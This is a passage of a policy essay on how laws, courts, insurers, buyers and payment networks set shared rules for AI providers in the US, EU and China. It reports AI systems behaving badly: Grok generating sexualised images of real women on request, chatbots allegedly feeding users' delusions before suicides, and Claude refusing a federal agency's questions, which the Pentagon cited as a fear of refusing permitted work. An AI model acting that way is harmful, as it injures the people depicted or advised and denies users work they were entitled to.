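The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), which Trump signed on 11 December, gives instructions only to officials, not to AI companies. The Attorney General must set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Secretary of Commerce must publish a list of "onerous" state laws and withhold certain broadband funds from states with such laws. The order also asks Trump's advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI.

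The order therefore doesn't directly change any provider's conduct, though it might change which laws states are willing to pass. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The order takes a side on a question of values. In it, Trump objects that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" may force models to produce false results so that protected groups fare no worse than others. People who think unequal results often come from biased data would say Colorado was trying to prevent false results.

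### The United States: the FTC's theory of truthful outputs

The order told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The Commission voted 2–0 to publish its answer as a proposal. Its reasoning, as FTC (2026) and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describe it, runs like this:

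1. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids companies to deceive consumers.
2. Consumers reasonably expect an AI system to pursue the aims they give it and to be objective and accurate, partly because of what companies tell them.
3. A company that steers its system towards an ideological aim it has not disclosed may therefore be deceiving them.
4. A state law may require such steering.
5. That law conflicts with Section 5, so federal law overrides it as far as the conflict extends.

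The weak points are the meaning of "accurate" and the step from deception to preemption. Suppose a hundred men and a hundred women apply for jobs, and software trained on the employer's past hiring recommends 30 of the men and 20 of the women. The developer adjusts it to recommend 25 of each. The adjustment makes the software less accurate if the past hires were the best candidates, but may make it more accurate if the managers who hired them were prejudiced. The FTC would have to decide which is true, and people with different views of discrimination would give different answers.

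The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concedes that a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by describing its model's aims truthfully. If so, the developer in the example could adjust its software as a state demanded, tell its customers, and obey both laws. The conflict on which preemption depends would remain only where honest disclosure was impossible or not enough.

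The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal. EFF (2026) argues that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which outputs are accurate enough, and that Section 5 gives the FTC no power to displace state laws that Congress has left alone. It expects the statement's vagueness to help officials put improper pressure on AI companies. EPIC also argues that the FTC cannot preempt state law.

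According to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), the proposal does not treat honest errors as violations in themselves, and companies can go on blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks. On a narrow reading, then, the count includes only providers that steer their systems towards hidden aims. Birch would have little to change because it tells everyone that a religious group owns it, whereas a provider that secretly favoured one political party would have to stop or disclose the bias. But if companies came to fear the Commission's idea of accuracy, every provider might move its answers towards what the commissioners consider neutral. The proposal would then have a large effect on providers' values, although it is not a statute and was approved by two people.

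### The United States: Colorado changes its law before a court rules

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which covered "high-risk" systems and gave companies a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, and EPIC (2026) reports that the Justice Department moved to join the case. The state's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*.

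The legislature acted before any ruling on that request. Its replacement bill, SB 26-189, passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, as the legal news site LawFuel reports, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) summarises what remains as transparency, documentation and consumer rights for cases where software materially influences an important decision about someone. The law applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's continuing challenge delays it.

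Colorado's original law would have settled, for every company selling software that ranks job applicants in the state, a dispute about what fairness between groups requires. The rewritten law mostly changes what companies write down and tell people, so it imposes almost no values on them. A job applicant in Denver, who has no say in which software an employer uses, will get some information about how the employer reached its decision, but the software may rank her just as it did before. In July, seven weeks after the rewrite, the FTC was still using Colorado as an example of a state that pushes companies to steer their models.

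xAI's lawsuit was not the only pressure against the common rule, so the order of events doesn't establish that the suit got it removed, or that this was the kind of capture Kukathas warns about. According to EPIC, Polis had publicly supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, so he may have wanted a weaker law whether or not xAI sued.

### The United States: the FRONTIER Act and section 9(b)

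Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill covers *frontier models*, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest developers would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents, and open their work to independent verifiers licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department.

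The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on finding that such a risk was imminent. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Disobeying an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience could mean prison.

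The bill's standard involves a value judgment, even though hardly any provider wants to cause a catastrophe. Verifiers would ask whether a company has reduced the risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10,000 people, which is ten deaths on average, but would save 50 lives by speeding up medical research. Someone who simply adds up lives would approve it, but someone who thinks a company may not endanger people who never agreed to the risk would not.

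*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies that an earlier draft of the bill would have covered. The July text uses different thresholds, but all five would probably still qualify. The bill could bind all five on decisions about releasing a model, though only when the Secretary and a company disagreed about the danger. Nothing in the bill concerns what their assistants tell users about politics, religion or assisted dying.

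Section 9(b) contains the ceiling. No state could adopt or enforce a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how they manage catastrophic risks
- audits and verification by outsiders
- reports of incidents to the authorities

Under Section 9(c), states could still apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own governments' AI systems.

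The word "new" leaves some doubt. California could argue that its existing law on frontier models imposes nothing new, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists that law, along with those of New York and Illinois, as the kind of statute the clause targets. If Congress passed the July text, judges would probably have to settle the point.

Section 9(b) would not threaten Cedar, because a state law forbidding every assistant to discuss assisted dying does not concern catastrophic risk and so falls outside all three areas. The July ceiling would stop states from setting different rules on audits and incident reports, on which providers disagree relatively little, but would leave states free to regulate what assistants may say.

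The scope of preemption has shrunk since the summer. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a broader draft that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI models. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The advocacy group Public Knowledge also opposed the draft, but backed the bill after the sponsors narrowed the clause to catastrophic risk, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Lori Trahan's office. Section 9 of the July text also removed the three-year limit. Fiefia was still attacking that limit in December ("Three years is a lifetime in AI"), but preemption with no expiry date is worse for someone worried about how long it lasts.

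On 19 November, Trahan's office released a new summary that changes the clause to "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. The sponsors had not published the full text by the end of the month, so the details could still change.

Somebody would then have to judge which laws are more protective. Suppose federal law required companies to report an incident within three days and to undergo an audit every year. A state might require a report within one day and an audit every two years. If a court compared the laws clause by clause, the state's reporting rule would survive and its audit rule would fail. If it compared them as wholes, it would have to choose one law outright, and so decide whether faster reporting matters more than more frequent audits. A floor leaves more room for the states than a ceiling does, but judges would still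 need some discretion to apply it.

Butler would accept a strong federal law that matched the best state protections, with courts resolving any direct contradictions. Schruers wants a harmonised national approach and says that preemption for its own sake is not the goal. Neither expects a comprehensive law soon, and Fiefia doubts that one will pass within twelve months. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that H.R. 9925 has 11 cosponsors from both parties but expects divided government to make the timing uncertain. If the present Congress does not pass the bill before it ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

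### The European Union: one rulebook with fines

The EU already has the kind of law the American sponsors are trying to write. Its AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in 2024, binds every company that offers an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, must document their models, inform the businesses that build on them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

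Most of these duties are paperwork or precautions and would score low on the count. The copyright policy is an exception, because it requires developers to identify and respect copyright owners' reservations of their works from text and data mining, and some developers would surely use those works if they could. Authors and AI companies disagree about who is right, and the EU has settled the question for all of them by requiring developers to respect the reservations.

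The Act also bans certain practices, including the use of deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. This ban is the closest any of these laws comes to a remedy for manufactured preferences, but it would probably not cover Cedar's year of persuasion if the arguments were honest.

The Act mostly limits how strict member states can be. Because its purpose is to create a single market, a national parliament may not add restrictions on AI systems in the areas the Act covers unless the Act allows them, as it does for laws that protect workers. In those areas, France generally cannot choose to be stricter than Poland, whereas California can currently be stricter than Texas.

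### How the Grok affair became a rule for everyone

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, along with AI-generated images of child abuse. One provider's behaviour seems to be a large part of the reason for the ban.

Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's assistant, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted, and Grok did so, often in public replies. After several governments protested, xAI first limited the image tool to paying customers and then, in mid-January, restricted edits that put real people into revealing clothes. Later that month, the European Commission opened an investigation into X under a different law.

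In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, mainly to simplify and delay some of its duties. Its draft contained no ban of this kind. In March 2026 the Parliament and the member states each added one to their own versions, and the final law includes it. The Grok affair happened between the Commission's draft and these additions, which is good evidence that it affected the timing.

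It is weaker evidence that Grok changed anyone's mind about the principle. Small "nudifying" apps had offered the same service for years, and people had already campaigned against them. In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that requires member states to make it a crime to produce and share such images, so lawmakers had condemned users' conduct before anyone blamed Grok. The affair probably explains why they extended the condemnation to the companies that supply the tools, and why they did so in a law meant to be about simplification.

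The ban changes little for the large providers. xAI, the obvious outlier, had mostly retreated before the ban applied, although the law now prevents it from going back. The ban matters much more to the nudifying apps, since it forbids their whole business. The women in the photographs were not the apps' customers, so competition would have kept rewarding the apps. Still, the case supports the relocation claim only weakly. Nozick's central authority could perhaps have issued the same ban as a protection against invasion, and few people outside that business disagree about the question it settles.

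### China: many providers and one source of values

China's AI providers include Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and many smaller firms. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers such a service to the public must uphold the "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to subvert the state or undermines national unity. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. By the end of March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, had registered 346 services, and it has registered more since.

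A technical standard that accompanies the rules sets out many of the registration requirements. A company needs a bank of at least 500 test questions that its system should refuse, and the system must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. The company also needs a bank of questions that the system should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and the system may refuse no more than 5% of those. So a provider can't comply by having its assistant refuse all political questions.

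The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot each refused about a third of the questions, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. DeepSeek and Baidu compete hard with each other, but a user who left one over its refusals would have gained little by switching to the other.

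Refusal rates do not prove that the regulations caused the refusals, since a model trained largely on censored Chinese websites might avoid the same subjects without being instructed to. But there is some evidence that the underlying models could answer. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained an open-weight DeepSeek model to discuss subjects the original avoided. The Chinese rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so Perplexity could make a change that a registered provider could not.

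Nobody knows how many of the registered companies would speak more freely if they could, and some of their owners may agree with the government. But a few commercially minded firms would be enough to give users an alternative, and the gap between Chinese and American models suggests that there would be more than a few. China is thus the clearest case of relocated authority, because users can choose among hundreds of services but the state has already decided how those services handle the questions it cares about.

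### How a licence can shrink the market without mentioning values

A registration scheme can also reduce choice through its cost. Suppose that all the AI providers in a country together earn an operating profit of $2 billion a year before the cost of complying with a licence, and that they share it equally. Each provider must pay the same yearly cost, and leaves the market if its share doesn't cover it. If *n* is the number of providers and *c* the cost for each one, a provider can stay as long as

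$2 billion ÷ *n* ≥ *c*, which means that *n* can be at most $2 billion ÷ *c*.

With a yearly cost of $20 million, there is room for 100 providers. With a cost of $400 million, there is room for 5.

An expensive licence might demand only audits and secure computers, so the count of providers that must change their answers would be zero. But suppose the expense cuts the number of providers from 100 to 5, one provider in twenty would offer an assistant willing to discuss assisted dying, and this willingness doesn't affect which providers survive. The chance that no provider is willing is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, among 100 providers, and 0.95^5, or about 77%, among 5. The licence would probably remove the option even though no official had considered it.

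Equal shares make the example simple but too optimistic. If one company earned half of the profit and the rest shared the other $1 billion equally, the market could support 50 companies besides the large one under the cheaper licence, and two under the expensive one. Established providers, even those that would never ask a legislature to ban a rival's opinions, might therefore welcome a costly licence.

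Rule-makers can avoid most of this by making the cost depend on the provider's size. The July text of the FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, so a patients' association adapting an open-weight model would not have to hire a verifier. If each provider paid a tenth of its profit instead of a fixed sum, the licence alone would drive nobody out. An inventory should therefore record what each rule costs the smallest provider it covers and how many providers it forces to change their answers.

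## Finding the common rules made by courts, insurers, buyers and gatekeepers

A country without an AI statute can still have common rules for AI providers. A court can make a provider pay for harm under law that predates computers. An insurer can decline to cover a product, and a government can refuse to buy it. Most AI companies also depend on another company's app store, card network or model, and that company can set conditions. A list of statutes and licences would leave out these rules, though some of them may affect what assistants tell people more than the FRONTIER Act would.

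### What a sensitive answer costs its provider

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Under *fault-based* liability, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict* liability, she need only show that a defective product or a dangerous activity harmed her, even if the defendant was careful.

Suppose a country has no AI statute, and each provider earns $0.02 by answering a sensitive medical question. One answer in 2 million leads to serious harm, and a court then awards $1 million. The expected damages per answer are $1 million ÷ 2 million = $0.50, 25 times what the provider earns. Even a provider that would like to answer, such as Alder, therefore refuses, and so does every other provider. A user who tried every assistant would be refused each time, as she would under a ban.

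Now suppose only 1% of claims succeed, perhaps because judges rarely accept that a conversation caused an injury. The expected cost falls to $0.005, the provider keeps $0.015, and so Alder answers. Birch may still decline on religious grounds, so users have a choice again, though neither company has changed its values. With these figures, answering is profitable as long as fewer than 4% of claims succeed.

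The choice between fault and strict liability can matter as much. Suppose a second program could check each answer for $0.005 and halve the frequency of harm, to once in 4 million answers. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The check prevents $0.25 of expected harm per answer, so under Hand's test a provider is at fault if it skips the check but not if it uses it.

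| Liability rule | Does the provider check its answers? | Expected cost per answer | Left from $0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, every claim succeeds | No | $0.50 | −$0.48 |
| Strict, every claim succeeds | Yes | $0.255 | −$0.235 |
| Fault-based | No | $0.50 | −$0.48 |
| Fault-based | Yes | $0.005 | $0.015 |
| Strict, 1% of claims succeed | No | $0.005 | $0.015 |
| Strict, 1% of claims succeed | Yes | $0.0075 | $0.0125 |

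Under the fault rule, Alder answers and checks. When only 1% of claims succeed, it answers without checking, because the check costs half a cent and would save only a quarter of a cent in awards. Users still get frank answers, but they suffer twice as much harm as they would if Alder checked.

Lawsuits that fail also cost money to defend. If every injury leads to a lawsuit and 1% of the lawsuits succeed, Alder can afford to answer questions only if the average suit costs it less than $30,000 to defend. What assistants say may therefore depend more on whether judges dismiss weak cases early than on the size of the awards.

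Alder could also raise its price. A patient who badly wanted an answer might pay $0.55 for it, in which case strict liability would make frank answers expensive, though still available. But most people use assistants for free or pay a monthly fee, and a provider would find it awkward to charge extra only for dangerous questions.

### Where the chatbot suits stand

The best-known American case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to invented characters on its app, Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defectively designed product. The company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no court decided whether they were liable to her.

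In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide, sued OpenAI in a California state court. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing in part that he had broken its terms of use. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two later suits over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. His estate sued in federal court. His mother's estate sued in state court, although she had taken no part in the conversations. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss the son's case merely because the mother's case existed. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT had caused either death. The state court has since joined the mother's case with a dozen others.

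The number of suits is still growing. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed separate suits against OpenAI that share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of the accusations resemble those Meta settled in August. Private plaintiffs brought five more complaints around the same time. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of them, announced three negligence suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Its press release gives only the plaintiffs' side.

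An outsider who sues under a fault-based rule can lose even when the AI system was wrong. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because he had not shown that the company had been careless. Under strict liability, OpenAI's care would not have been a defence.

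Providers changed their products while these cases were pending. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and soon added the root-level rule discouraging emotional reliance on its models. Character Technologies stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Legislators and regulators were also pressing both companies, so the suits may not have been the only cause. Companion apps such as Replika went on selling adults the attachment that ChatGPT discourages. Liability has so far pushed the largest providers in the same direction but left some choice among smaller ones.

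### Europe's rule on defective products

The European Union is moving closer to the strict version of the invented case. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim, whether or not they bought it, and the company cannot use its terms of use to exclude liability. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes that proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link, and it can order the company to disclose evidence.

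This directive helps some outsiders much more than others. Someone injured by an assistant's advice may have a claim even if a friend asked the question. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software has no claim under the directive, because it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Discrimination and lost income are not enough by themselves.

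It is uncertain how much the directive will change what chatbots say, because the EU's legislators also stated that information is not a product. An Austrian newspaper column once recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice hurt herself. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An American appeals court reached a similar conclusion in 1991 about an encyclopedia of mushrooms, after two readers who relied on it needed liver transplants.

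If judges compare a chatbot to the newspaper, its answers will mostly fall outside the directive and providers can be franker. Providers will have reason to refuse more if judges instead compare it to a machine with a dangerous design, as Garcia's lawyers did. The directive calls a product defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so judges will have to decide what that means for people who ask a machine for advice.

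### Insurers between the court and the provider

The expected cost of an answer is a poor guide for a provider that one award would bankrupt. Suppose the patients' association from earlier answers a million sensitive questions a year and earns $20,000. If 1% of claims succeed, it would pay an average of $5,000 a year in awards. But a single award of $1 million would take fifty years of its income, so it will answer only if somebody insures it.

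American insurers have begun to exclude this kind of risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. Verisk's clauses apply only if an insurer adopts them, but shared wording makes it easy for many insurers to adopt the same exclusion.

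Other firms attach conditions to AI insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its cover to its own standard, AIUC-1, which requires companies to test their AI agents for data leaks, security holes, invented facts and harmful outputs. Most of these requirements involve little judgment about values, since hardly any customer wants an agent that leaks data. Testing for harmful outputs is different, because someone has to decide which outputs count as harmful. If an insurer included frank talk about assisted dying, the patients' association would have to drop the subject or find another insurer.

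Finding another insurer might not be hard while insurers disagree with each other, and the largest AI companies can pay many claims themselves. I therefore expect insurers to set rules mainly for small providers and for businesses that put assistants in front of customers. But the dissolution claim relies on those same small providers to serve people with unusual values.

### Does liability only enforce rights?

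Libertarians can reasonably reply that nobody in the invented case told Alder what to say. The court only made it pay for an injury, as it would make a driver pay, and it would have treated Birch and Cedar the same way. Nozick's central authority would presumably need some law of this kind, since a right against invasion is worth little if invaders never have to compensate anyone. On this view, liability protects rights that people already have and adds no new values.

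Liability also has advantages over a ban. A provider doesn't need permission in advance, and if it disagrees with the courts it can pay damages and carry on. Judges and juries decide one dispute at a time, so the powerful groups Kukathas describes have no single office to capture. But those groups can still shift precedents in their favour over time by settling the cases they expect to lose and fighting the ones they expect to win.

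But libertarians disagree about which rights liability should enforce. Richard Epstein argued in *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973) that causing harm should normally be enough for liability, because a fault rule makes judges weigh costs and benefits for everyone. Murray Rothbard wanted to confine the law to physical invasions of people and property, and he rejected damages for defamation on the ground that nobody owns other people's opinions of him. A court that followed Epstein might charge Alder the full $0.50 an answer if it accepted that a conversation can cause an injury, while one that followed Rothbard would probably charge nothing. Users would get different assistants depending on which view the court took.

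Nozick saw part of the difficulty. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he found it hard to imagine how a theory of natural rights could provide a principled limit on the probability of harm that people may impose on others. One in 2 million is such a probability, and the theory that was supposed to keep the authority neutral does not settle whether it is too high.

Assisted dying is a case where the definition of harm matters even more than its probability. Suppose a terminally ill woman discusses her options with Alder's assistant, then travels to a country where assisted dying is legal and ends her life. Her brother sues Alder because he believes its assistant helped to kill his sister, although she saw it as helping her make her own choice. Before the court can calculate anything, it must decide whether her death was an injury for which Alder should pay, and Alder and Cedar disagree about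 that.

I think the libertarian reply shows that liability usually settles less than a ban does and leaves more room for dissent, but not that liability settles nothing. Krier's point that bargaining must start from somebody's allocation of rights also applies to lawsuits.

### Courts that remove rules

Courts can also strike down rules made by others. Under the First Amendment, the US government can restrict speech because of its content only if it has a compelling reason and uses the narrowest means, and few restrictions pass this test. If an assistant's answers counted as protected speech, courts would probably strike down a law forbidding every assistant to discuss assisted dying. The First Amendment would then protect Alder from Cedar far more reliably than competition could.

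American judges have not decided whether a chatbot's output counts as speech under the First Amendment. Character Technologies argued that the amendment barred Garcia's claims. Judge Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. The settlement then ended the case.

The law is clearer when a person uses AI to say something. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election material, in a suit by a satirist who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, but wondered whether this is still true if the company leaves the choice to an AI system. A provider that trains its assistant to follow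 a detailed public document can more plausibly claim to be expressing itself than one that cannot predict what its assistant will say.

Whether chatbot answers are protected speech would affect lawsuits as well as statutes. Since 1964 the Supreme Court has treated an award of damages for speech as a government restriction that must satisfy the First Amendment. A ruling that the answers are protected could therefore reduce the share of claims that succeed. In the invented case, if that share fell from 10% to 1%, every refusal could become an answer. The ruling would also leave some injured people without compensation. So a court that removes a common rule still decides something for everybody, though it usually leaves the next decision to providers and users.

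### The government as a customer

Governments have more freedom to choose what they buy than to regulate what everyone else buys. Trump relied on this distinction in his July 2025 order on what he called "woke AI". Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". But he thought that, as a buyer, it had a duty to avoid models that put ideology before accuracy. The order tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

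The order also contains a view about who breaks these uncontroversial-sounding rules. In the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Trump names diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI, an example that supporters of Colorado's original ban on algorithmic discrimination would not have chosen.

The government softened the principles when it turned them into contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, first proposed banning vendors from building "partisan or ideological judgments" into their models. It dropped the ban after receiving more than 75 comments, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Vendors must instead make reasonable efforts to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government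 can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend it at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and generally does not apply to AI that contractors use only for their own office work, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, objects in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". If a civil servant asks how to cope with stress and Birch's assistant suggests prayer, an official might well call that unsolicited ideology. The same official might not object to an assistant that suggested meditation.

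A buyer's condition becomes a common rule only if it reaches people who don't work for the buyer. Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) predicted that the order would affect the whole industry, because the government buys so much. Whether it does depends on the cost of keeping a separate government version. Suppose federal contracts bring Birch $40 million a year in profit. If a separate version costs $15 million a year, Birch will build one and leave its public assistant alone. If it costs $60 million, Birch must change its assistant for everyone or give up the contracts. It will change the assistant if doing so would drive away less than $40 million of other business.

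Large providers can evidently afford to make a separate version for the government. Anthropic has offered it models called Claude Gov, which have looser restrictions than the commercial ones. A small provider may have to choose one version for all its buyers.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested how far a buyer can go to change an AI provider's rules. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms had always forbidden its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic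 gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

Both sides had serious arguments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also said that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. According to the court's summary in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department replied that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. An elected government has a strong claim to command its own army, even against a supplier with good motives.

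The dispute already affected more than one company. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Any provider that wanted to sell to the department had to accept the law as the only limit on use. The clause was a choice about values, since at least one provider would have kept stricter limits and some Americans would have wanted it to. The people most affected by a surveillance system are those under surveillance, who are outsiders to the contract.

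Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. When it refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. A few days later he formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems.

Hegseth's announcement went far beyond choosing a vendor, because a firm that sold boots to the army could no longer have used Claude to write its advertisements. If the announcement had stood, other providers would have learned that they could lose private customers as well as public contracts by keeping a restriction the government disliked.

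Two courts then reached different results, and Anthropic has so far won only part of what it wanted.

- On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, and that the law Hegseth cited there did not allow him to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. It also said that the department was free to choose its own AI vendor.
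- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a parallel designation under a different statute by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority did not dispute the California court's view that its statute requires a bad motive. It held that the second statute does not. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that both do.

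The majority wrote that the case turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions, but they thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by contract.

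The courts also interpreted similar evidence differently. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The California court discussed what seems to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and gave it little weight. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. The California court also found that Anthropic cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the department has it. That finding weakens the fear that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, but it does less to answer the worry that Anthropic might train its next model to refuse more.

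The department may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would grant it, because since 2018 the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

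The dispute gives some support to each side of the larger argument. Anthropic kept its two limits, its commercial customers still have a provider that holds them, and a court stopped the government from punishing everyone who dealt with the company. A difference in values that a powerful buyer wanted to remove survived in the market. But the department set the terms for its own work, and private citizens could not change that by choosing a different assistant.

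### Card networks and model suppliers

Private companies can also make common rules if enough providers depend on them. Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models, banned several kinds of extreme sexual material in spring 2025 and said payment companies had demanded stricter rules. Its card processor dropped it in May anyway. Civitai said some payment companies consider AI sites that allow adult content too risky, even when the content is legal. That same month, it banned models made to imitate real people, citing new laws as well as pressure from payment companies.

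Few people would defend imitating real women without their consent, so that part of the change resembles the EU's ban on nudifying apps. But adults disagree about legal images of invented adults, and many of Civitai's users plainly wanted them. Visa and Mastercard handle most card payments outside China. A website that loses one payment processor can look for another, but every processor that accepts their cards has to follow their rules.

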